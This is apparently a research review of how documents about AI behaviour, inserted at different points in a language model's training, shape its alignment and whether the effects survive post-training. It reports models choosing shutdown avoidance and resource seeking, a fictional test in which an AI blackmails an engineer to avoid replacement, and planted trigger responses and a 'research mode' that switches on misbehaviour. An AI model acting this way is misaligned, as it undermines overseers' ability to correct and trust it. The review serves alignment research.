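Tice and colleagues found that trait documents changed a base model most when they came at the end of training, as expected from the forgetting curves. After post-training, documents spread over the whole run did as well as late ones or better. Two other studies from 2026 also compared placements, in models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. None of the three studies inserted documents only early in training.

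### Documents about AI systems behaving well or badly

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on how its training text describes AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model trained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed every document that their blocklist flagged as being about AI and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each received about 5 billion tokens of these documents in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining.

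The two-option test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The misaligned option in each question is an action that would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Models answered eight versions of each question, using four prompt formats with the options in both orders. The synthetic documents cover 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

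| Training data | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

*Share of misaligned choices by the base models.*

The documents about good behaviour worked almost as well on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the held-out ones. Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned choices, which suggests that ordinary text pushes a model towards the misaligned options. The trait documents therefore had to counteract the rest of the data, and 1% was enough.

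What the model learned may still be narrow. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including versions of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, that featured a kind AI companion. The stories were much less effective than the documents about high-stakes decisions, which resembled the test more closely. The main documents hardly changed the base models' scores on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness.

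### Throughout, in midtraining only, or at the very end

To compare placements, the researchers started with copies of the ordinary model from the end of pretraining. Some copies were trained on synthetic documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of the run. Others went through ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. The paper calls this the final 1% of training, but 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is about 0.2%.

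All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. The researchers tested the models with and without a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. One prompt described the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Documents | Placement | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
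|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

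*Share of misaligned choices on the covered questions.*

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, including on the held-out questions. With documents about good behaviour, misaligned choices on those questions fell from 5.9% to 4.3% to 0.6% as the documents were placed later in training.

After post-training, placing good documents throughout training gave the lowest rate, 13.2%, but placing them in the final billion tokens gave a similar rate, 15.2%. The standard errors across prompt versions are 1.5 and 0.7 points respectively, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, there was practically no gap.

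Placing documents only in midtraining was clearly less effective than placing them throughout. Tice and colleagues conclude that documents in midtraining capture most of the benefit, which is true of the base models. But after post-training, midtraining-only documents reduced misaligned choices by 10.7 points, about half the 21.7-point reduction from documents placed throughout. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, they achieved about four fifths of the reduction from placement throughout.

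The researchers repeated the comparison on training data from which they had removed ordinary text about AI. After post-training, the rates without a system prompt were 15.6% when the good documents appeared throughout, 20.4% when they appeared only in midtraining, and 11.9% when they appeared in the final billion tokens. Midtraining only again had the highest rate, but this time the final billion tokens had the lowest.

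Surprisingly, a model that saw documents about bad behaviour throughout training chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, 26.9% against 34.9%. When the same kind of documents were placed late in training, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

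### Why 9% became 13%

The 9.2% and 13.2% are from the same model, before and after post-training. The 9.3% in the last column was also measured after post-training, but with a system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the documents and the post-training data. The documents are about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly teach a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests.

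A mismatch explains why post-training didn't help, but not why it did harm. Post-training more likely changed how the models approach such questions in general than made them forget the documents. The model did process about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data without the documents, but the learning rates in supervised fine-tuning sum to only about 0.15, compared with about 1.3 in midtraining, and preference optimisation added almost nothing. By that measure, post-training should have erased little, yet the model that saw good documents in the final billion tokens went from 0.9% to 15.2%.

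A difference in the prompts accounts for little of the rise. The questions for the base models, unlike those for the post-trained models, began by telling the model that it was an AI. When the researchers added the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rate fell only from 13.2% to 12.4%.

The remaining effect was fairly stable. When Tice and colleagues trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice data, the models' rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. But when they fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one that had seen documents about good behaviour throughout.

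### What else differed between the placements

The models that saw documents throughout training saw 5.5 billion tokens of them, and the others saw 0.5 billion. This elevenfold difference could help explain the first group's narrow lead after post-training, so the lead is weak evidence for starting early. But the extra documents may have added little. Models usually approached their final rates of misaligned choices early in midtraining, which suggests that fewer documents would have been enough.

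The learning rates differed too. Many of the documents spread throughout pretraining arrived late, when the rate was low. In both midtraining and the final billion tokens, the rate restarted at three quarters of its original peak and fell to zero.

Each condition had a single training run, because a run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000. The error bars show how much the results vary between prompts, not between runs. The models that saw trait documents throughout training also saw the rest of their data in a different order.

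The test format also complicates the comparison between early and late documents. Tice and colleagues added 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that the base models could take the test. Only the midtraining documents appeared alongside these questions. If training on both together leads a model to associate the documents about AI with that kind of question, late documents would have an advantage unrelated to forgetting.

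Comparing midtraining with the final billion tokens avoids most of these problems. Both conditions used the same 0.5 billion tokens of documents, pretrained model, batch size and range of learning rates. The final billion tokens took only about 240 updates, so every document in them was recent at the end of training, while a document in midtraining could have nearly 12,000 updates after it. In the base models, the more recent documents had more effect, as the forgetting curves predict. However, the conditions still differed greatly in the concentration of documents, which may also change their effect. Documents made up half of the final billion tokens but only 1% of midtraining.

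### When more documents had less effect

Forgetting can erase the effect of early documents but can't reverse it. The models with documents throughout had the same amount in midtraining as the midtraining-only models, plus 5 billion tokens earlier. If the effects of documents add up, these models should have moved at least as far as the midtraining-only models. Among the base models they moved less, most clearly with bad documents, where the rate was 50.8%, compared with 67.2% for the midtraining-only models. Something other than forgetting must have contributed.

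A rough calculation shows what forgetting alone would predict. It uses the forgetting time s of about 12,000 updates from the leaked test questions. If documents arrive evenly over T updates, then at the end

share of their effect left = (s / T) × (1 − e^(−T/s))

Pretraining lasted about 119,000 updates, so 10% of the effect of its 5 billion tokens of documents would remain when it ended. Midtraining would cut that to 3.7%, equivalent to about 0.19 billion tokens of fresh documents. The documents in midtraining would keep 63% of their effect, equivalent to another 0.32 billion tokens. The table compares these totals with the results for good documents.

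| Placement | Predicted effect, in tokens of fresh documents | Fall in misaligned choices, base model | Fall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.50 billion | 35.5 points | 21.7 points |
| Midtraining only | 0.32 billion | 38.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Final billion tokens | 0.50 billion | 43.8 points | 19.7 points |

The prediction is that documents spread throughout training and documents placed in the final billion tokens have equal effects, and that documents placed in midtraining have a smaller one. This matches the post-trained models well, except with bad documents, where the model that saw them throughout training ended up better than the ordinary model. The prediction is also wrong about the base models. Since it succeeds in one case and fails in several, the match is probably a coincidence.

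Midtraining checkpoints show that, at least for the bad documents, the discrepancy arose in the first 2,000 updates. The model that had seen these documents throughout pretraining became much less misaligned, even though it kept seeing them at the same rate. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no explanation. The learning rate had just risen about 19-fold, which could have erased earlier learning, but a higher learning rate should also have helped the model learn from the new documents. The model had also just started training on multiple-choice questions, so its scores before and after may not measure the same thing.

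### Safety data that start after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each and varied when the safety interventions began. Before that point, a model saw only text that a classifier had rated safe. Afterward, its data also included material based on harmful web pages. The researchers rewrote some of these pages to explain the danger and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For one set of models, they also marked harmful text with a special tag. A comparison model saw only safe text for the whole run, which they label a 100% start.

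This material teaches a model how to handle harmful requests and doesn't describe an AI's character, so it is related to trait documents but isn't an example of them. The researchers measured how often each model went along with harmful requests at three points: after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one pass of fine-tuning on a set of school maths problems. The maths stage tests whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the safety training.

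With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after both pretraining and instruction tuning. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After training on the maths problems, the 20% start did best, and the 60% start seems to have lost its advantage. That would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that models with and without early exposure can look alike until further fine-tuning reveals a difference.

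Starting at 0% was best when the researchers used the tag to guide the output with a method called SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. It depends on how well a model has learned to associate the tag with harmful text, and an earlier start gives the model more examples. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more accurately when it used the activations of models with an earlier start, especially those trained with the tag.

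The researchers also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make them comply. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack better than those that started at 0% or 100%, so the 0% start was not the best in every SafeBeam test. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to the attack's success.

An earlier start also means more safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that timing must matter too, because more data did not consistently make the models safer. But the same pattern would appear if a moderate amount of safety data worked best, whatever its timing. The study also seems to have had only one pretrained model for each starting point and type of data, so some of the differences in safety could be random variation between runs. Training models on a fixed amount of safety data, spread over longer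 or shorter periods, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

Once introduced, safety data continued for the rest of training, so the comparison shows only whether the earliest portion adds anything. With ordinary sampling, including safety data in the first fifth of training brought no clear benefit. The model may have forgotten this early data, or it may have learned the same things again from later safety data. With SafeBeam, the early data usually helped.

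### The same comments, early or late

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of data much better. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, an assistant reacts to the text according to a written list of values, which the researchers call a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion. The researchers gave one model with 3 billion weights the comments throughout training, gave another the same comments only in a late stage, and combined both schedules for a third. The learning rate was constant for most of the run and then fell to zero, without a restart.

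After identical post-training, the model that saw comments throughout pretraining chose the action that fits the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a model without comments and 25% for guessing. On moral dilemmas that the comments did not target, it chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw comments only late. The late-only model did no better on these dilemmas than the model without comments. However, it was at least as good as the model with comments throughout at resisting prompts designed to get around its refusals.

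The gap depended heavily on scale. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the two placements differed by only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early.

Most of the benefit appeared only in post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model with comments throughout chose risky actions 2.8 points less often than the model without comments. After supervised fine-tuning on answers written in the same style as the comments, the gap was 18.2 points. Testing only the base model would have missed most of this benefit. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, late placement looked better in the base models than it turned out to be.

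The model that saw the comments twice gives the best evidence that early documents can change what a model learns from later ones. Before post-training, the late stage reduced its risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%. The same stage had little effect on the model that had not seen the comments before. Tice and colleagues found the opposite, that earlier documents seemed to weaken the effect of midtraining. Both findings are tentative because they rest on single runs.

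The late-only model also had two disadvantages unrelated to timing. Its late stage put one annotated document in each training sequence and filled the rest with padding, so covering all the comments took about 73,000 updates instead of the usual 25,000. In this stage, the model also learned only from the comments, with the surrounding documents as context. In a small-scale version of the experiment, Minder and colleagues trained a model with comments throughout but kept it from learning the text of the harmful documents. That model followed the constitution little better than one trained without comments. The late-only model had learned the documents earlier in the run, but the benefit may depend on learning a document and its comment together.

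Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on chemistry. All of them got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those that had seen comments throughout pretraining stayed ahead. Seeing the comments did not protect the models' resistance to harmful requests, which fell in every model and recovered when the researchers mixed in 5% safety data.

### Which predictions did these studies test?

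Two of the forgetting-curve predictions concern late and evenly spread documents, and both have now had a partial test.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| If midtraining raises the learning rate again, documents placed there beat evenly spread ones | True of base models, false after post-training |
| Without such a restart, late documents beat evenly spread ones | False for values, roughly true for resisting harmful requests |
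| The effect of early documents fades once the documents stop | Not tested |
| It fades even without weight decay | Not tested |
| It fades faster if later text contradicts the trait | Not tested |
| The trait and the memory of the documents fade at about the same speed | Not tested |

The test with a restart was a stricter test of late placement than the prediction required, because the evenly spread documents continued through midtraining and outnumbered the late ones. Late documents still had the larger effect in the base models. The test without a restart used equal amounts, so its result counts more heavily against the prediction. Based on the forgetting curves, late documents should have had an advantage of four to six times over evenly spread ones, but the late-only comments had almost no effect on the dilemmas.

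Part of the failure may come from when the researchers measured. The curves describe a base model at the end of its training and don't show how post-training uses what the model has learned. But even before post-training, when recency should have helped most, the late-only comments had little effect on the model's answers to the dilemmas.

The comparison between ordinary data and data without text about AI comes closest to testing the effect of contradiction. When good documents appeared throughout training, base models made misaligned choices 9.2% of the time with ordinary data and 4.2% without text about AI. After post-training, the rates were 13.2% and 15.6%. The documents continued to the end in both cases, so the comparison measures how much other text weakens their effect, not how fast it fades once they stop.

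### The missing early-only condition

No published experiment appears to have added trait documents only early in pretraining and then tracked the trait through the rest of it. Most studies instead add documents to a model that has already finished pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in three existing base models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used roughly 5 million tokens about compassion. These designs suit a developer who can't afford a new pretraining run, but they can't show how documents seen early in pretraining affect a model.

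The closest evidence concerns other kinds of behaviour. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints from one pretraining run, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on text that planted a hidden response to a trigger. All three learned it within four batches, so the amount of earlier training made little difference to learning. When they continued training the latest checkpoint on clean text, the response weakened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time, as memory of single passages does. They show this weakening only for the latest checkpoint, after training on a large amount of planted text. In the other close case, the pronoun rule, extra examples given only early in training did not preserve the behaviour.

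Researchers could test the missing condition with the models that Tice and colleagues trained on synthetic documents throughout. They would start from the checkpoints at the end of pretraining and run midtraining without any synthetic documents, which would take about a tenth of the compute of a full run. By the rough calculation above, 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining should then have about 60% of the effect of 0.5 billion tokens in midtraining. The percentage would be lower if the restarted learning rate speeds up forgetting.

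A stricter test could use the pretraining checkpoints published by Minder and colleagues. Their models with and without comments saw the same documents in the same order, so the model without comments can serve as the control. Someone could take an early checkpoint of the model with comments, continue training it on the plain documents, and compare it with the control at regular intervals. A full run of the smaller model takes at most 790 GPU-hours, and that model showed a clear benefit on the constitution test, choosing correctly 37% of the time with comments throughout training and 26% without them. In the larger model, most of the benefit appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, so each comparison would require fine-tuning a copy of both checkpoints.

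## Do the effects of trait documents survive post-training?

Trait documents often still affect a model after post-training, but a small number of fine-tuning examples can override them. In one experiment, a model trained on documents about a rulebook followed the rules in 90% of its decisions after neutral fine-tuning. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the opposite choice, it followed the rules in only 13%, although it could still explain and endorse them.

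Post-training could make a model forget documents, just as later pretraining text does, but forgetting is probably not the main danger. In OLMo 2, 89% of the average effect of inserted documents on the probability the model assigned to them remained after the full post-training recipe. Post-training also teaches a model how to act, and its examples may support the documents, contradict them or be unrelated to them.

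### A rulebook and a profit motive

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* uses an invented world called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can have one of two motives, following the Charter or following Coin. A clerk who follows the Charter considers only crews that have enough skill, have made fewer than three voyages that week and have any speciality the voyage needs. From these, the clerk picks the crew with the fewest voyages that year, breaking ties by longest wait, then most deferrals, then registry rank. A clerk who follows Coin picks the cheapest crew. The Charter has no rule about cost, so the researchers could set prices to make the two motives lead to the same choice or different ones.

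They first trained base models on memos, audit reports and similar documents about clerks with one of the two motives, mixed equally with ordinary text. They then trained the models on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, followed by 8,192 example assignments. In the version they call ambiguous, both motives led to the same crew in every example, so it was impossible to infer the assistant's motive from the examples. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different crews.

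The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. Its main versions trained on 190 million tokens of documents (about 47.5 million distinct tokens, each used four times). A control version trained only on ordinary text at that stage.

| Documents in midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
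| None | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

*Share of choices that followed the Charter.*

When the examples were ambiguous, favouring neither motive, the documents largely determined the model's choices. Most of this effect appeared only during fine-tuning. Before training on the example assignments, the Charter model picked the Charter's crew 33% of the time and often gave an unusable answer. After training on the ambiguous examples, it picked that crew 90% of the time, while the control rose from 16% to 37%. Minder and colleagues' assistant comments likewise had most of their effect only after supervised fine-tuning.

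### How 164 examples outweighed millions of tokens

The conflicting examples made up 2% of the data, or 164 of 8,192 examples. The paper gives three different figures for their total length: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example had between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the total should be between about 49,000 and 197,000. The lowest figure is therefore slightly too small, but either of the others is possible. The model trained only on the assistant's answers, which made up about 2% of each example, so it learned from at most about 4,000 tokens of conflicting answers in each of two passes.

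Forgetting over time can't explain the reversal. Both versions of the fine-tuning had the same number of updates and learning rate, and the model trained only on ambiguous examples still followed the Charter.

A better explanation is that the other 98% of the examples did nothing to preserve the Charter motive. Both motives gave the right answer on those examples, so a model could switch to Coin without making more mistakes on them. Only the 164 examples distinguished the motives, and all of them favoured Coin. They also lowered the control from 37% to 5%.

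Adding more documents helped little. With 1 billion tokens about the Charter, the model followed it 89% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning and 17% with the conflicting examples. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model trained on 190 million such tokens, the rate fell from 75% to 5%, no better than its control.

The documents' effect persisted more in the opposite direction. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air trained on documents about Coin still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. The paper describes this as a reversed preference too, but the model still chose Coin more often than the Charter. Most of these results come from one training run each, so some of the difference between the two directions could be due to chance.

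### Knowing the rules without following them

The researchers also questioned the Charter model fine-tuned on ambiguous examples and the one fine-tuned with 2% Coin examples. They scored about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the Charter's rules. Both could recite the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and both sometimes applied them to unrelated problems, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. Their answers also showed similar support for following rules over making a profit. Evaluating the models only through conversation would have revealed almost no difference between them, although one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

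The fine-tuned models also responded differently to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model chose the Charter's crew at a steady rate as the price gap between that crew and the cheapest one grew. After fine-tuning on the conflicting examples, the rate fell sharply as the gap grew.

Reminders did not restore the behaviour. Versions of Gemma 3 27B trained on the Charter documents did not clearly change their choices when told to act as an AI dispatcher, or when the prompt named the Charter and told them to follow it. Their choices clearly changed only when the prompt spelled out the rules. A model may therefore be able to recall information when asked but not use it to make decisions, even when the prompt refers to it.

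Reinforcement learning produced a similar split between knowledge and action. The researchers trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the change in weights to the released assistant model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter version chose the Charter's crew 40% of the time and the control 20%. (The paper's text gives the gain as 34%, not 20 points.) After reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points and both versions preferred Coin.

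In a separate run with written reasoning, the Charter model often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in the documents. It then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

The reward may explain why the model settled on Coin. In an ambiguous case, the model is rewarded for choosing the right crew whatever its reason, so reinforcement learning can strengthen whichever method the model already uses most. Before this training, the Charter version was already choosing Coin more often than the Charter, 32% to 26%.

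### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope models will learn the rest from documents. To test this, the researchers used documents covering all seven of the Charter's rules for choosing a crew, but fine-tuning examples that depended on only five. Every fine-tuning example now favoured the Charter.

Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents, so the examples alone were enough. For the other two rules, the documents helped, but not reliably, raising the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

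Even this gain came partly from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through particular cases, and the rest described the rules in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with more description, the gain shrank. The paper reports a reduction of "a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B, but it is unclear whether these are the shares of the gain that were lost or kept.

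In a related test that is easier to interpret, the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule from the documents and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous examples. The model followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% without any documents. Description alone therefore produced about a third of the gain. If this holds for other traits, a document that tells how Tessel corrected a particular dose should work better than one that merely calls Tessel honest.

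A second setting shows that fine-tuning can weaken a behaviour without contradicting it. The researchers invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on correct programs that used four of the rules but did not need four others.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
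| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

*How often models used the four rules that appeared only in the documents.*

The models became better at writing Python 4 programs overall, but they usually solved problems without the four missing rules. For instance, they wrote out matrix multiplication instead of using the language's special operator. Fine-tuning had apparently taught them a programming style that didn't need those rules.

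The larger models in the table also saw more documents, which may explain why they seem to retain such rules better. When every model saw 40 million tokens of these documents, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four rules fell from 41% to 10%, about as low as in the smallest model.

### When fine-tuning supports the documents

Anthropic found more lasting effects when later training encouraged the same traits as the documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. In a fictional test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the best mixture of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

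Four versions of a small Claude model went through reinforcement learning to test whether the gains lasted. Two had the same ordinary fine-tuning, but only one of them was trained on the constitution documents, so comparing them isolates the effect of the documents. The other two combined the documents with better fine-tuning data. All four versions became better behaved during reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the documents persisted throughout.

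However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported the documents, unlike the examples in Dispatch, which conflicted with them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

Recall was a better guide to behaviour in their results. Among models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, those that knew more facts about the constitution also behaved better in the blackmail test. In Dispatch, however, the documents stayed the same and only the fine-tuning changed. Recall may be a fair guide to how well a model has learned from documents but a poor guide to how fine-tuning has since changed its behaviour. Even in Anthropic's experiments, reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the models' answers to open-ended questions about their values.

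Google DeepMind's interpretability team also combined documents about desired traits with conversations that demonstrated them. The team credits the conversations with making the traits hold up in new situations.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples favoured cream cheese, while the documents linked that preference either to affordability or to America. The researchers then checked whether the model favoured affordable or American things more generally.

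*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats this experiment with six models and checks whether the documents and examples do more together than separately:

interaction = (score with both − score with examples alone) − (score with documents alone − score with neither)

The interaction was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents often changed the models' values by themselves, so a comparison that doesn't correct for this can attribute their effect to fine-tuning.

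Li and colleagues also combined documents about a specification for good behaviour with fine-tuning examples that followed it. The stress test reproduced the documents' benefit in Qwen2.5-32B. On fictional dilemmas, the model misbehaved 6% of the time with both the documents and fine-tuning, and 44% with fine-tuning alone. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples opposed the specification, these rates rose to 31% and 65%. When 20% did, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original assistant model.

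The documents provided much more protection here than in Dispatch, where they lost nearly all of their effect when 2% of examples conflicted with the specification. One likely reason is that the other 98% of examples supported the specification here, whereas in Dispatch they were neutral. Even so, replacing 2% of the supporting examples with conflicting ones increased misbehaviour fivefold.

Li and colleagues' own results had suggested that the model with documents was more resistant to opposing examples. But in their graph, that model misbehaves about 50% of the time before it sees any opposing examples, while another graph in the same paper shows 5%. The 50% starting rate was already close to the original model's, so the opposing examples had little room to increase it.

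### When later training is about something else

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' published documents about well-behaved AI, another on their documents about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

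The researchers conclude that the effects "tend to disappear" after reasoning training, but the results depended on the test:

| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents | Good documents best, bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Conversations | Similar results for good and bad documents on most tests, both at least as good as no documents |
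| Tasks for AI agents, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

So some of the original effect survived reasoning training. The lack of a difference on agent tasks could mean that reasoning training removed an effect, or that documents about fictional dilemmas never had much effect on such tasks.

Documents about bad behaviour improved the results in conversations, which is also odd. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made the model more aware of alignment failures, which may have helped it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their surprising result with documents about bad behaviour.

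*Alignment midtraining for animals* measured how a narrower value fades. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both on general instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
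|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

*Score on a test of moral reasoning about animals.*

The model trained on the documents lost its advantage, but its score didn't fall steadily. It dropped 29 points over the first 2,500 examples, then rose 4 over the next 2,500, where the gap closed because the other model improved faster. General instruction tuning can also raise scores on this test, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the final 52% still came from the documents. The comparison also favoured the documents from the start, since the model trained on them saw about 27 times as many tokens about compassion.

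Another comparison in the paper suggests that the effects persist. A model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained significant after instruction tuning. This control is more informative about whether the effects survive, because neither set of documents mentioned compassion for people.

The researchers suspect that the effects of their documents faded more than those in Tice and colleagues' work because they started from a model that was already an assistant. But they also report a large loss after supervised fine-tuning in an experiment that started from the base model, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation. The small number of documents or the training method, which updates only a small set of added weights, may also matter.

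An effect can also stay hidden until further training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 120 billion weights on documents saying that AI systems misbehave on purpose in a special research mode and behave well everywhere else. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the mode.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, while telling it in the prompt that it was in the research mode. Without the prompt, it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. What the model had learned about the research mode had therefore survived about 258 million tokens of unrelated conversation and changed how it learned from the dangerous advice. But the method did not work reliably in models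 with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and a plain instruction during fine-tuning to give bad advice worked better than the documents.

### Why some effects last and others vanish

The amount of later training doesn't explain the differences well. In Tice and colleagues' study, documents about well-behaved AI still reduced misaligned choices after about 4 billion tokens of post-training, most of which dealt with different subjects from the test. Only 164 short examples overrode the Charter, but they taught the opposite choice on exactly the task in the test.

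The amount of later data does matter when the data are similar in kind. The four missing Python 4 rules faded further after 1,024 programs than after 256, and misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose with the share of opposing examples. To predict whether a trait will last, a developer should therefore look first at what the post-training data train the model to do in situations where the trait matters, and then at the amount of those data.

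Whether a model appears to have kept a trait can also depend on the test. Questions about the documents mostly measure knowledge, and two-option questions about similar scenarios measure a choice close to the text. Tasks in which an AI agent has to act on its own resemble the documents much less. A study that only asks about the documents will tend to find that the trait persists, while one that only uses agent tasks may find no effect. Running all three kinds of test before and after post-training would show whether an effect on a given test disappeared or was never there.

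### Does inserting documents earlier help them survive?

None of these studies shows that the timing of trait documents within pretraining affects how well their effects survive post-training. Tice and colleagues found no consistent order among their placements after post-training, and the other studies all added documents to models that had already finished pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* includes a small comparison of documents inserted before instruction tuning and nine tenths of the way through it. It draws no conclusion about which placement lasts longer, and both placements come too late to test the effect of timing within pretraining.

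OpenAI's researchers chose midtraining because it was easier to test, and they leave earlier insertion for future work. Feng and colleagues' results with music and instruction data give some reason to expect that earlier insertion would help. But preserving a model's ability to predict a kind of text is different from preserving a choice that later examples directly train against.

Researchers could adapt the Dispatch experiment to test this by inserting the same Charter documents during pretraining in one model and during midtraining in another, then fine-tuning both on ambiguous examples. If the two models followed the Charter equally often, the researchers could add conflicting examples a few at a time. If earlier insertion makes a trait more durable, the first model should need more conflicting examples before it switches to Coin.
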